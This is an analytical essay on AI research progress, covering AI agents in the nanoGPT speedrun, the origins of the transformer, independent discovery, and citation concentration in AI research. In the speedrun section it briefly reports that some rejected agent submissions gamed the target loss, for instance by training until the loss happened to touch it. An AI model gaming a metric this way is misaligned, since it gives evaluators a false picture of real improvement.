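If progress depends partly on the number of attempts, AI agents could make many of them. By April 2026, the contest's official history credited agents with four records, each shared with a person. These records cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, or about 4% in total. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and none as invented, but added that recent human records were not very different. One agent, Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Wang (2026) later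 pointed to a larger gain, of about 3%, from an AI research project at Recursive.

Co-credited records do not show how much the people helped, so METR also ran six models on their own. Each started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no speedup that remained when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR's estimate implies that people would have achieved about 4% for the same money. The comparison disadvantages the agents, because experiments made up most of their costs and the human estimate leaves experiments out.

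GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two models' ideas. But the maintainer called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered them less useful than human contributions for training other models. The maintainer did like GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads text. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the target loss, for instance by training until the loss happened to touch it.

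METR connects such results with *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. If agents can find only the easier improvements, they will do well on a small budget but then fall behind people, however long they keep working.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is the clearest test of new ideas. The AI company entered two agents in a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. The agents completed about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

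The agents were good at testing settings and combining methods, but their best results relied on optimizers that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also dropped some optimizers without first retuning the learning rate, a familiar mistake that makes extra attempts less useful because an agent may discard good ideas.

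Agents have improved quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that the agents of the time struggled to reproduce 19 known records, even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 newer models. The best model, Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps. That would have easily beaten the earlier human record, but the record had fallen to about 2,600 steps by then, and Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to it.

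The speedrun suits agents especially well because they can time a run and learn within minutes whether an idea has worked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on tasks like this is weak evidence of how agents would do in research that lacks such a clear test. Its evidence is two case studies, in each of which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

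## Whether the transformer would have been invented anyway

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency language models gained up to 2023. The importance of the 2017 paper also depends on how much later researchers would have invented the transformer without it.

### The parts that already existed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Most of the transformer's components came from papers of the previous three years or so.

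| Component | What it does | Earlier work they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | Gives the network access to every word of the source sentence | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 |
| Adam | An optimizer, the forerunner of AdamW | Kingma and Ba, 2015 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train | He and colleagues, 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 |
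| Self-attention | Relates the words of a single text to one another | Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016, and others |

Earlier neural translators had to encode a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio kept a separate list for each source word, and their network learned how much weight to give each one when choosing the next word, a method called attention. According to Lex's notes on their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, a network trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 17.8 BLEU without attention and 26.8 with it. BLEU measures how closely machine translations match human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

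Researchers had usually combined attention with a recurrent network, which reads a text in order, as the LSTM does. One exception came in 2016, when Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Three rival designs had already removed recurrence, because a recurrent network reads words in order and cannot process them all at once. The Extended Neural GPU and ByteNet came out in 2016, and ConvS2S appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer. All three relied on convolution, which combines neighbouring positions layer by layer. In ConvS2S, relating two words twice as far apart takes about twice as many operations. In ByteNet the number of operations grows only logarithmically with distance, and in a transformer it stays constant.

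### What the 2017 paper added

Vaswani and colleagues made self-attention the main way of passing information between words. Their paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Noam Shazeer proposed scaling the attention scores, running several sets of attention in parallel (called heads), and marking word positions with sine waves. For each position, an attention head calculates

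output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / [exp(q · k₁ / √d) + … + exp(q · kₙ / √d)]

where

- q is the query, a vector for the position that the network is updating
- kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value, two vectors for position i
- d is the number of entries in each key.

The weights aᵢ always add up to 1. Suppose two positions have scaled products of 1 and 0 and values of 5 and 9. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 9, or about 6.1. Other researchers had already used this kind of attention without the division by √d. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large products were making training harder.

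The translation results were strong, though less so for the smaller transformer:

| System | Training compute for German (FLOP) | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 9.6 × 10^18 | 25.2 | 40.5 |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 7.7 × 10^19 | 26.4 | 41.3 |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 × 10^18 | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, big | 2.3 × 10^19 | 28.4 | 41.8 |

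Vaswani and colleagues also varied the base model and tested each version on a separate set of German translations, where the standard version scored 25.8. With one head instead of eight it scored 24.9, and with 32 heads 25.4. Removing dropout, an older technique, lowered the score to 24.6, so this borrowed component mattered more than having several heads. Replacing the sine waves with learned position vectors, as in ConvS2S, gave almost the same score, 25.7.

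None of these experiments removed the residual connections, layer normalisation or Adam, and none put recurrence back into an otherwise identical model, so they can't show how much of the transformer's performance came from the new design and how much from the components it borrowed.

### Schmidhuber's priority claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, says he published a kind of transformer in 1991. Maier reports in *Five Months in Munich* that Schmidhuber repeated this claim in a June 2026 essay, with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI. The claim is based on fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to change the weights of another. The second network's weights then act as a short-term memory.

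The connection is easiest to see in the mathematics. A fast weight programmer can store each value with its key by adding their product to a grid of numbers, M. Multiplying M by a query retrieves

Mq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + … + (kₙ · q)vₙ

A fast weight programmer computes attention without the exponential and without the division that makes the weights add up to 1. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that it is equivalent to linearised self-attention, a later simplification of the transformer's attention.

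The fast weight formula is not equivalent to the 2017 design. With products of 1 and 0 and values of 5 and 9, it gives 5 instead of 6.1. More importantly, M stays the same size however long the text is. If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be at right angles to one another, so once there are more than d keys, a query for one value also returns parts of others. The original transformer avoids this by keeping every key and value, which takes more memory and calculation.

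Schmidhuber's wording is sometimes narrower than the headline claim. In a complaint quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he says that Ashish Vaswani failed to mention Schmidhuber's early work on what is now called a transformer "with linearized self-attention", and notes that the normalisation differs. The 2017 paper cites Schmidhuber for the LSTM and research on why recurrent networks are hard to train, but not for fast weights.

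Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* replies that no evidence shows fast weights influenced the 2014 attention paper. Bahdanau says the idea arose independently in Bengio's laboratory, partly from his memory of how his eyes moved between two texts during translation exercises at school. Turing Post also objects that the word "attention" does not appear in Schmidhuber's 1992 paper, but this objection is weak because Schmidhuber dates his use of the term to 1993.

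Maier takes a middle position. He accepts that the mathematics of linear attention existed in the early 1990s, but credits Vaswani and colleagues with finding a combination that worked on real text and suited modern chips. He also agrees with Schmidhuber that inventors should get credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it.

If the 1991 and 2014 mechanisms count as the same idea, two groups discovered it independently, 23 years apart. The gap is weak evidence that the idea would have taken long to rediscover, because the computers of 1991 were far too slow for anyone to see what it could do. Bahdanau thinks attention was inevitable once graphics chips were fast enough.

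Neural language models have a similar history. According to Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* (2025), Bengio and colleagues published an influential one in 2003, but it took about a decade to have its full effect because such networks were so hard to train. As late as 2012, two researchers wrote that training took weeks even on moderately sized datasets, and that simple tables of word sequences were still far more common.

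### How often scientists duplicate discoveries

Merton collected 264 multiple discoveries made between 1600 and 1950, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later gathered 1,434 in a decade of manual searching. Neither collection shows how common multiple discoveries are, because both leave out the discoveries that only one person made.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with a model. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution:

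P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

where P(n) is the chance that exactly n people make the discovery and μ is the average number who do. If μ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, two people make 18%, and three or more make 8%. A good fit would mean that chance can explain the pattern of multiples, without assuming that some discoveries become ripe at a particular time.

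Li and colleagues found that the Poisson model fits badly. It predicts fewer discoveries with many discoverers than they found in Merton's and Simonton's collections, 880 cases from a protein database, and their own data. They still think Merton was right about inevitability.

A long tail doesn't necessarily support that conclusion. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but discoveries with six discoverers are almost eight times as common as when every discovery has the same average, and the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. A field can therefore produce some discoveries with many discoverers while many others have no second discoverer. Discoverers who influenced one another could also create a long tail, and Li and colleagues describe the multiples as not independent.

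Their own data come from 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a disruption index above 0.2. They treated papers as possible multiples if they displaced the same most-cited reference. They supported this approach by finding that highly disruptive papers shared a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% expected by chance.

This shows that papers tend to displace work in their own area, but the labels are as broad as "molecular biology", so two papers that displace the same reference may answer different questions. The later researchers may also have read the earlier paper. By this rule, ConvS2S and the transformer would count as the same discovery if both had displaced the 2014 attention paper, even though convolution is central to ConvS2S and the transformer doesn't use it. Li and colleagues also left out conference papers, so the transformer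 paper was not in their data.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn have more direct evidence of independence. Of the 80 physics papers they checked by hand, 34 explicitly mentioned a parallel discovery. This confirms that important discoveries can have twins, but 34 out of 80 is not the general rate, because the method had selected papers that looked like twins. Fan Huang's search at ICLR found only one pair on the same topic, but its rules would have missed many.

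The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that come closer to measuring a rate:

| Evidence | Estimated share duplicated |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| US patent applications, based on disputes decided from 1998 to 2014 | 0.02% |

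Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an idea would stay lost. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10% instead, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12% (0.9^20).

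But researchers have to see the importance in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Political barriers provide some evidence that such ideas can stay unknown for decades. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

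### What a delay would have cost

Without the 2017 paper, the field might never have found the transformer. It might have found it later, or it might have adopted a different design that did much of the same work. These outcomes have very different costs. A simple estimate of the loss is

V = B × [T₁ + (1 − s)(T₂ − T₁)]

where

- V is the benefit lost without the paper
- B is the benefit that the design brings each year
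- T₁ is the number of years until a substitute appears
- s is the share of the benefit that the substitute provides
- T₂ is the number of years until the same design appears or becomes obsolete.

Suppose the design is worth 100 units a year and stays useful for 20 years:

| Without the paper | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same design appears after six months | 50 units |
| The same design appears after five years, with no substitute before then | 500 units |
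| A substitute worth 80% as much appears after one year, and the same design after five | 180 units |
| A substitute worth 80% as much appears after one year, and nobody ever finds the same design | 480 units |
| Nobody ever finds the design or a substitute | 2,000 units |

If a good substitute came quickly, never finding the exact design could therefore set AI progress back less than finding it five years late. The substitute might have resembled fast weight programmers, which *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes as an established family of recurrent networks with a grid of numbers as memory. In a 2016 abstract reproduced by New Savanna (2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues already proposed fast weights as a way to implement attention to the recent past. Nobody knows what value of s such a network would have had.

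The calculation also assumes a constant yearly benefit, but the transformer has become far more valuable since 2017. If a one-year delay had pushed back every later language model by a year, the loss would have been a year of benefits at today's level. However, chips would have kept improving during the delay, so developers could have scaled up a late transformer faster and made up some of the time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of average progress, but this measures how large an improvement it was, not how long others would have taken to invent it.

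### How long the field might have waited

The best evidence that the transformer would soon have been invented anyway is that nearly all its components were available by 2016 and several groups were trying to remove recurrence. Faster training had obvious and immediate value in translation. Testing the idea also took little compute, since the base transformer trained in 12 hours on eight chips.

A rival would not have needed to get every detail right. Using only one attention head lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, and leaving out dropout lowered it by 1.2. If those losses add together and carry over to the main English-to-German test, a transformer with both faults would have scored about 25.2, matching ConvS2S while using a third as much compute. Few researchers in 2017 would have left out dropout, so even a flawed first attempt would probably have looked promising.

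A large volume of research makes a landmark paper easier to replace, because a long wait for the same design is unlikely when several groups are working independently. If one group had a 20% chance each year of finding the transformer design, it would have a 36% chance of finding it within two years. With five such groups, the chance that at least one would find it in the same two years is 89%.

But there were fewer independent groups than rival designs. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote both the Extended Neural GPU paper and the transformer paper, and Vaswani and colleagues thank Nal Kalchbrenner, the lead author of the ByteNet paper, for comments. ConvS2S is the clearest case of outside competition.

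The argument for a long delay is that a step can be hard to think of even if it looks obvious once someone has taken it. These researchers wanted to remove recurrence and knew about attention, but their rival designs used convolution. Bahdanau had helped introduce attention to translation three years earlier, but he told Karpathy that he "did not have the foresight" to make it the core operation of a network. When he saw the transformer paper, he immediately told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead.

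The transformer's importance was also hard to see in advance. In 2017 it was a better translation system, and its much larger advantage became clear only as developers trained bigger models. If ConvS2S had kept improving, translation researchers might have been satisfied with convolution for years. Clancy's reasoning implies that fewer people would have pursued an idea whose value was so hard to foresee than its eventual value justified.

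Deciding which of these arguments is stronger takes judgement, as does deciding whether ConvS2S came close to the transformer or was a step in another direction. The dates, citations and test scores are on record, but nobody has measured the yearly chance that another group would have found the transformer, and the 20% figure is only an illustration.

The least plausible outcome is that the transformer would never have been invented, because many researchers were already using attention and chips were improving quickly. A delay of one to three years before someone built a network mainly from attention seems more likely than a delay of a decade. The long waits after 1991 and 2003 were largely due to a lack of computing power, which was much less of an obstacle by 2017.

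The exact design is less certain. Clancy suggests that only the main trunk of scientific knowledge is robust, and that its branches and twigs could have grown in other places. Another group might well have arrived at attention without recurrence but chosen a different way to mark positions or divide the work among heads. The position marking would hardly have mattered, since learned vectors worked almost as well as sine waves. A choice that limited how well the network scaled could have mattered far more, and researchers might not have noticed the limit for years.

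## Who writes the influential papers, and what concentration changes

A paper's influence can depend on its author as well as its content. In 1968 Merton, the sociologist who had studied multiple discoveries, described how famous scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. He named this the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have plenty. Papers can benefit in the same way, because each citation makes a paper easier to find.

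Suppose two equally useful papers start with ten and five citations. Each later author cites one of them, with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. By the time the papers have 1,000 citations between them, their expected totals are 667 and 333. The expected gap has grown from five to about 333 even though the papers are equally useful, and the paper that started behind has only about a 9% chance of finishing ahead.

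The Matthew effect is hard to measure in real papers because nobody knows which ones were equally useful to begin with. A paper with ten early citations may have been better from the start.

### Well-connected authors

Jie and colleagues studied 17,942 papers that appeared at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2005 and 2024. For each paper, they built a network of researchers from earlier publications, with a link between any two who had written a paper together. One of their measures of a researcher's position is closeness:

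closeness = (N − 1) / (sum of distances to the other researchers)

where N is the number of researchers in the network and a distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two people. If A has worked with B, B with C, and C with D, then B's distances are 1, 1 and 2, and B's closeness is 3/4 = 0.75. A's distances are 1, 2 and 3, so A's closeness is 0.5.

Jie and colleagues also designed their own version, which gives more weight to repeated collaborations. They added up the scores of a paper's authors, giving less weight to those listed later, and compared the total with the paper's citation rank among papers from the same year. The correlation was 0.397, so this total could account for about 16% of the variation in rank (0.397²). The number of authors alone had a correlation of 0.263 with rank.

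An author's position in the collaboration network over the previous 16 years predicted citations better than their position over the previous year. Jie and colleagues' measure worked best when it gave more weight to old collaborations, which they had assumed would matter less than recent ones.

Much of the 16% can also be explained by what the papers are about. Jie and colleagues trained a language model to predict a paper's citation rank from its title and abstract. Its predictions, along with the conference, year and similar details, explained 60.5% of the variation, and adding the authors' positions raised this to 60.8%. That increase may be an underestimate. The model did worse on papers outside its training data, which suggests that many of the papers in this comparison were in that data and that its predictions left too little for other factors to explain.

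The effect was also small in a separate test on held-out papers. Adding network position reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 2.4% to 4.8%, depending on the prediction method. In the best case, the typical error fell from 19.2 percentile points to 18.8.

Jie and colleagues conclude that connections bring citations regardless of a paper's content. The timing partly supports this, because they measured each network before the paper came out, so the paper's own citations could not have created its authors' connections. They also found that papers ranked higher when a co-author was at least 50% more central than the first author, after controlling for the text, the number of authors and the first author's position. The difference is about four percentile points for a paper that would otherwise rank in the middle. They connect this with honorary authorship, which means listing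 a senior researcher who did little of the work.

The same results would appear if able researchers tended to work together. Someone who does good work for 16 years will gain many collaborators, and a well-connected co-author may bring better ideas, more computing power or a useful dataset. Readers can learn a paper's subject and main claims from its title and abstract, but very little about whether the experiments were careful or the code works. To separate unearned attention from ability, researchers would need to compare papers of equal quality by authors with different connections, and nobody can measure quality well enough to do this at scale.

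Citation ranks also reveal little about landmark papers. A paper with 1,000 citations and one with 100,000 may both be in the top 1% for their year, so whatever made the second more famous hardly affects the results.

### Papers that companies fund

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They used the acknowledgements to identify who funded each paper. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, not only Big Tech, and listed 3,136 company funders.

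The share of papers with company funding grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These papers were cited much more than others:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favours small groups. If doubling a citation threshold always halves the number of papers that reach it, the h-index grows with the square root of the number of papers. Two groups with identical citation patterns,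 one with 4,801 papers and the other with 25,190, would then have percentages that differ 2.3-fold. The reported difference is 3.3-fold, so group size could explain much of it. The medians avoid this problem and still show a twofold gap.

Funding explains very little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that it accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

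Acknowledgements are also an imperfect record of who paid. If a company's employees write a paper and thank no outside funder, the paper may count as unfunded. This might explain why Gnewuch and Ruas found that, until 2022, AI papers cited unfunded papers more than company-funded ones, relative to the size of each group. That is hard to reconcile with a median of ten citations unless the unfunded group contains some very influential papers.

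Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them. The paper describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, but papers with other funding and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. Company-funded papers also cited only slightly more recent research. The average paper they cited was 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers, a range of about three months.

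### Academic and industry teams

Grouping papers by their authors' employers gives a different picture from grouping them by funder. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 by whether the team was academic, industry or mixed. Papers published by industry teams in 2015 were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the top 10% for citations five years later.

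Some of the gap came from differences in the teams themselves. In a statistical model of 149,303 papers, mixed teams received about 63% more citations than academic teams, and industry teams about 30% more. After Liang and colleagues controlled for team size, field, year, and the authors' experience and earlier citations, the advantages shrank to about 39% and 20%. (These percentages assume that the model used natural logarithms.)

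The average disruption score was also 42% higher for industry papers than for academic ones. Average scores on this index are usually close to zero, so a small difference can look like a large percentage. Scores rose sharply after 2010 for all three kinds of team. This supports the idea that AI papers became more disruptive as deep learning spread, a view Wu and colleagues attributed to an earlier study.

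Academic teams scored higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. One of their examples of a highly novel paper used Bayesian neural networks to interpret chest X-rays with uncertain labels. Their example of a highly cited paper was the one that introduced the Adam optimizer. Papers that connect distant fields score high on this measure, so a paper introducing a simple method that thousands of researchers go on to use can score low.

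Mixed teams of industry and university researchers did not combine the strengths of both sides. Their papers tended to be highly cited and less novel, like those of industry teams, when the first and last authors worked in industry. They were more novel and less cited when both worked at universities.

Other studies disagree about how large the citation gap is, or whether there is one. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with a company co-author received significantly more citations, and they review earlier results:

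- Hartmann and Henkel (2020) found no significant difference between corporate and academic papers among 15,000 articles from five conferences between 2004 and 2016.
- Hagendorff and Meding (2021) found that company papers had higher median citations, using 10,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019.
- Klinger and colleagues (2020) found a similar advantage among about 90,000 preprints, even after allowing for the topic, the year and the number of institutions involved.

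Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation patterns may have changed after the period Hartmann and Henkel covered. If so, the companies' advantage appeared around the time AI research began to need much more computing power.

The studies also conflict on whether industry or academia is more inclined to cite its own papers. Liang and colleagues describe an "industry bubble", in which industry teams favour industry papers while academic teams cite both kinds. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the preference for citing one's own group was weakest in company-funded papers. The first study sorted papers by employer and the second by funder, so both could be right, but neither is strong evidence that companies gain prominence by citing themselves.

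### Whose ideas spread

A citation does not show which of a paper's ideas the later author used. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska et al., 2023) therefore tracks phrases through the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. Its main measure, the sticking factor, is the chance that a phrase in one paper's abstract also appears in the abstract of a paper that cites it. If 100 papers cite Google papers whose abstracts contain a phrase, and 30 of those 100 have the phrase in their own abstracts, its sticking factor for Google is 0.3.

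Giziński and colleagues found that, across all phrases, academia, large technology companies and companies in general had similar sticking factors. But when they compared the same phrases across groups, the phrases spread most readily from large technology companies and least readily from universities.

These two results are compatible. Academics wrote almost 98% of the papers, including many on specialised subjects whose terms can spread well among a small number of researchers. Comparing identical phrases is the fairer test of whether the source matters, because it holds the topic roughly constant, but it doesn't control for the quality of the work. A company paper and a university paper may mention the same technique, while only one shows how to make it work.

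The phrases are also a rough stand-in for ideas. Giziński and colleagues examined the 251 highest-scoring phrases by hand and judged about 20% to be unrelated or meaningless, including "paper" and "results". They counted different names for the same idea separately.

A few companies dominate even within industry. In these data, large technology companies contributed to 38% of company papers but received 57% of the citations to them.

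### Whether fame exaggerates a few papers

If well-known authors and companies attract extra attention, citation counts will overstate the importance of their papers. The best evidence that this happens is the comparison of identical phrases and the higher citation ranks of papers with a well-connected co-author.

The measured advantages of 20% and 39% seem too small to explain why a few papers are cited so much more than the rest. The top 1% of papers at a typical AI conference receive roughly 19 times as many citations as the average paper. However, the measured advantages are averages over many thousands of papers. Under the Matthew effect, citations attract more citations, so the effect could be much stronger for the few papers that are already widely known.

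Some of the extra attention is also deserved. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, which Meta created and researchers throughout the field use. The paper that introduced it has many citations because the software is useful. Meta's resources helped make the software good, which is a different advantage from having a famous name.

Experiments that measure performance are less affected by fame, since an author's reputation doesn't change how fast a model trains. But fame can still affect them indirectly, because researchers put more work into improving a famous design, such as the transformer, than into improving its rivals.

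### Who can run the large experiments

Concentration also determines who can discover improvements that appear only at large scale. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working only in industry produced 81%.

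The gap is widest for large language and image models. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced one. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different set of 173 widely cited models. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 of those models and academic teams produced two.

Scarce computing power can make a large research field as slow to find an improvement as a small one. Suppose 100 groups each have a 2% chance per year of finding a certain improvement. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 87%. If only five groups can train models large enough to reveal the improvement, the chance falls to about 10%. The other 95 groups may publish as many papers as before, but they no longer add to the number of useful attempts. A landmark paper would then be harder to replace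 than the size of the field suggests.

The example probably exaggerates the loss. A company with far more computing power can run many more experiments, so five companies may make as many attempts as dozens of university groups. The companies also hire from the same pool of researchers, which can spread ideas between them even when they don't publish.

Hardware also varies a good deal within industry. Besiroglu and colleagues collected hardware details from 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful on average as academic teams did, but only around 30% of them had more than the best-equipped academic team.

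Many important discoveries have not needed the largest computers. The 2014 work on attention came from a university laboratory, the transformer already had an advantage in small models, and Muon came from a public contest. Academics can also study large models without training them. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65. But how much outsiders can learn this way depends on which models companies choose to release, and examining a finished model is much easier than testing a different way of training one.

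### Whether the field narrows

A few powerful organisations could also draw researchers towards topics that suit those organisations. Giziński and colleagues report that Klinger and colleagues found companies concentrated on applying deep learning and improving the computing behind it, and were less interested in other AI techniques. Academics may follow the companies' lead. Färber and Tampakis report that Hagendorff and Meding found academic papers took up fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" about two years later than company papers did.

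The compute divide can also push academics out of a topic. Besiroglu and colleagues searched about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning for terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, each 10% rise in a topic's use of these terms went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.8% fall in language modelling. The figures don't establish whether academics left because they lacked computing power or whether industry expanded faster in topics that already interested it.

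Academics who leave an expensive topic may switch to other topics, which would make the field more varied. The higher novelty scores of academic papers are consistent with this. Academics also publish many more papers than companies do, so companies can narrow the field only if many academics imitate them.

Company-funded papers cite a slightly narrower range of fields than other papers do. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of the citations in company-funded papers went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for unfunded papers. In all three groups, most of those fields were branches of computer science. The 251 phrases that spread best in the data from Giziński and colleagues were fairly varied, and 70 of them were medical terms. Those data show AI methods reaching many subjects, but the methods themselves could still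 be growing more alike.

Narrowing has mixed effects on the importance of individual papers. It makes landmark papers easier to replace on crowded problems and harder to replace in neglected areas. If a field concentrates on the wrong problem, a single paper that redirects it could be very valuable.

### Research that companies do not publish

All these studies count published papers, so they miss any research that companies keep secret. Besiroglu and colleagues list reasons for companies to publish, such as attracting recruits, impressing investors and preventing competitors from patenting an idea. But publishing also carries the risk that rivals will copy valuable results. Companies therefore have most reason to hide the methods that give them the largest advantage, which may be the ones that matter most in explaining progress.

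Even when companies describe their work, citation databases may leave it out. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta released its report on the LLaMA language model as a preprint and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. They suggest this practice may help explain the decline in company-funded conference papers after 2020. Giziński and colleagues say the standard databases exclude publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes their influence hard to measure.

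Unpublished company research could skew a citation study in either direction. If companies hide hundreds of small improvements, published landmarks will get credit for progress that came from many people. If they hide a few major discoveries, progress will look more gradual than it was. Researchers cannot determine from citations which is more common.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post disclosing how well successive OpenAI models had predicted a fixed set of text during development. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka called the disclosure "great and rare transparency".

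overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code before any post-training. It reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 is about 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

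The loss figures combine the effects of better designs, better data and more compute, so they do not identify the methods behind the speed-up. A change this large would be central to any history of AI progress, but it could have come from one major discovery, many small improvements or a much larger budget.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. gw recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but treats it as the default that other explanations must improve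 on.

Steady research can look like a sudden advance in such a record. Suppose a company's research would lower its models' loss by 0.05 a year, but technical problems keep it from using the improvements for two years. The published figures will stay flat and then drop by 0.1 when the next model appears. Someone who saw only the models might credit a breakthrough rather than two years of steady work.

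The acceleration also may not mean that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold. The fit rests on few models, and the test contains only code, so adding code to the training data could lower the loss without an equal improvement elsewhere. Two broad measures of AI capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use multiple output tokens.

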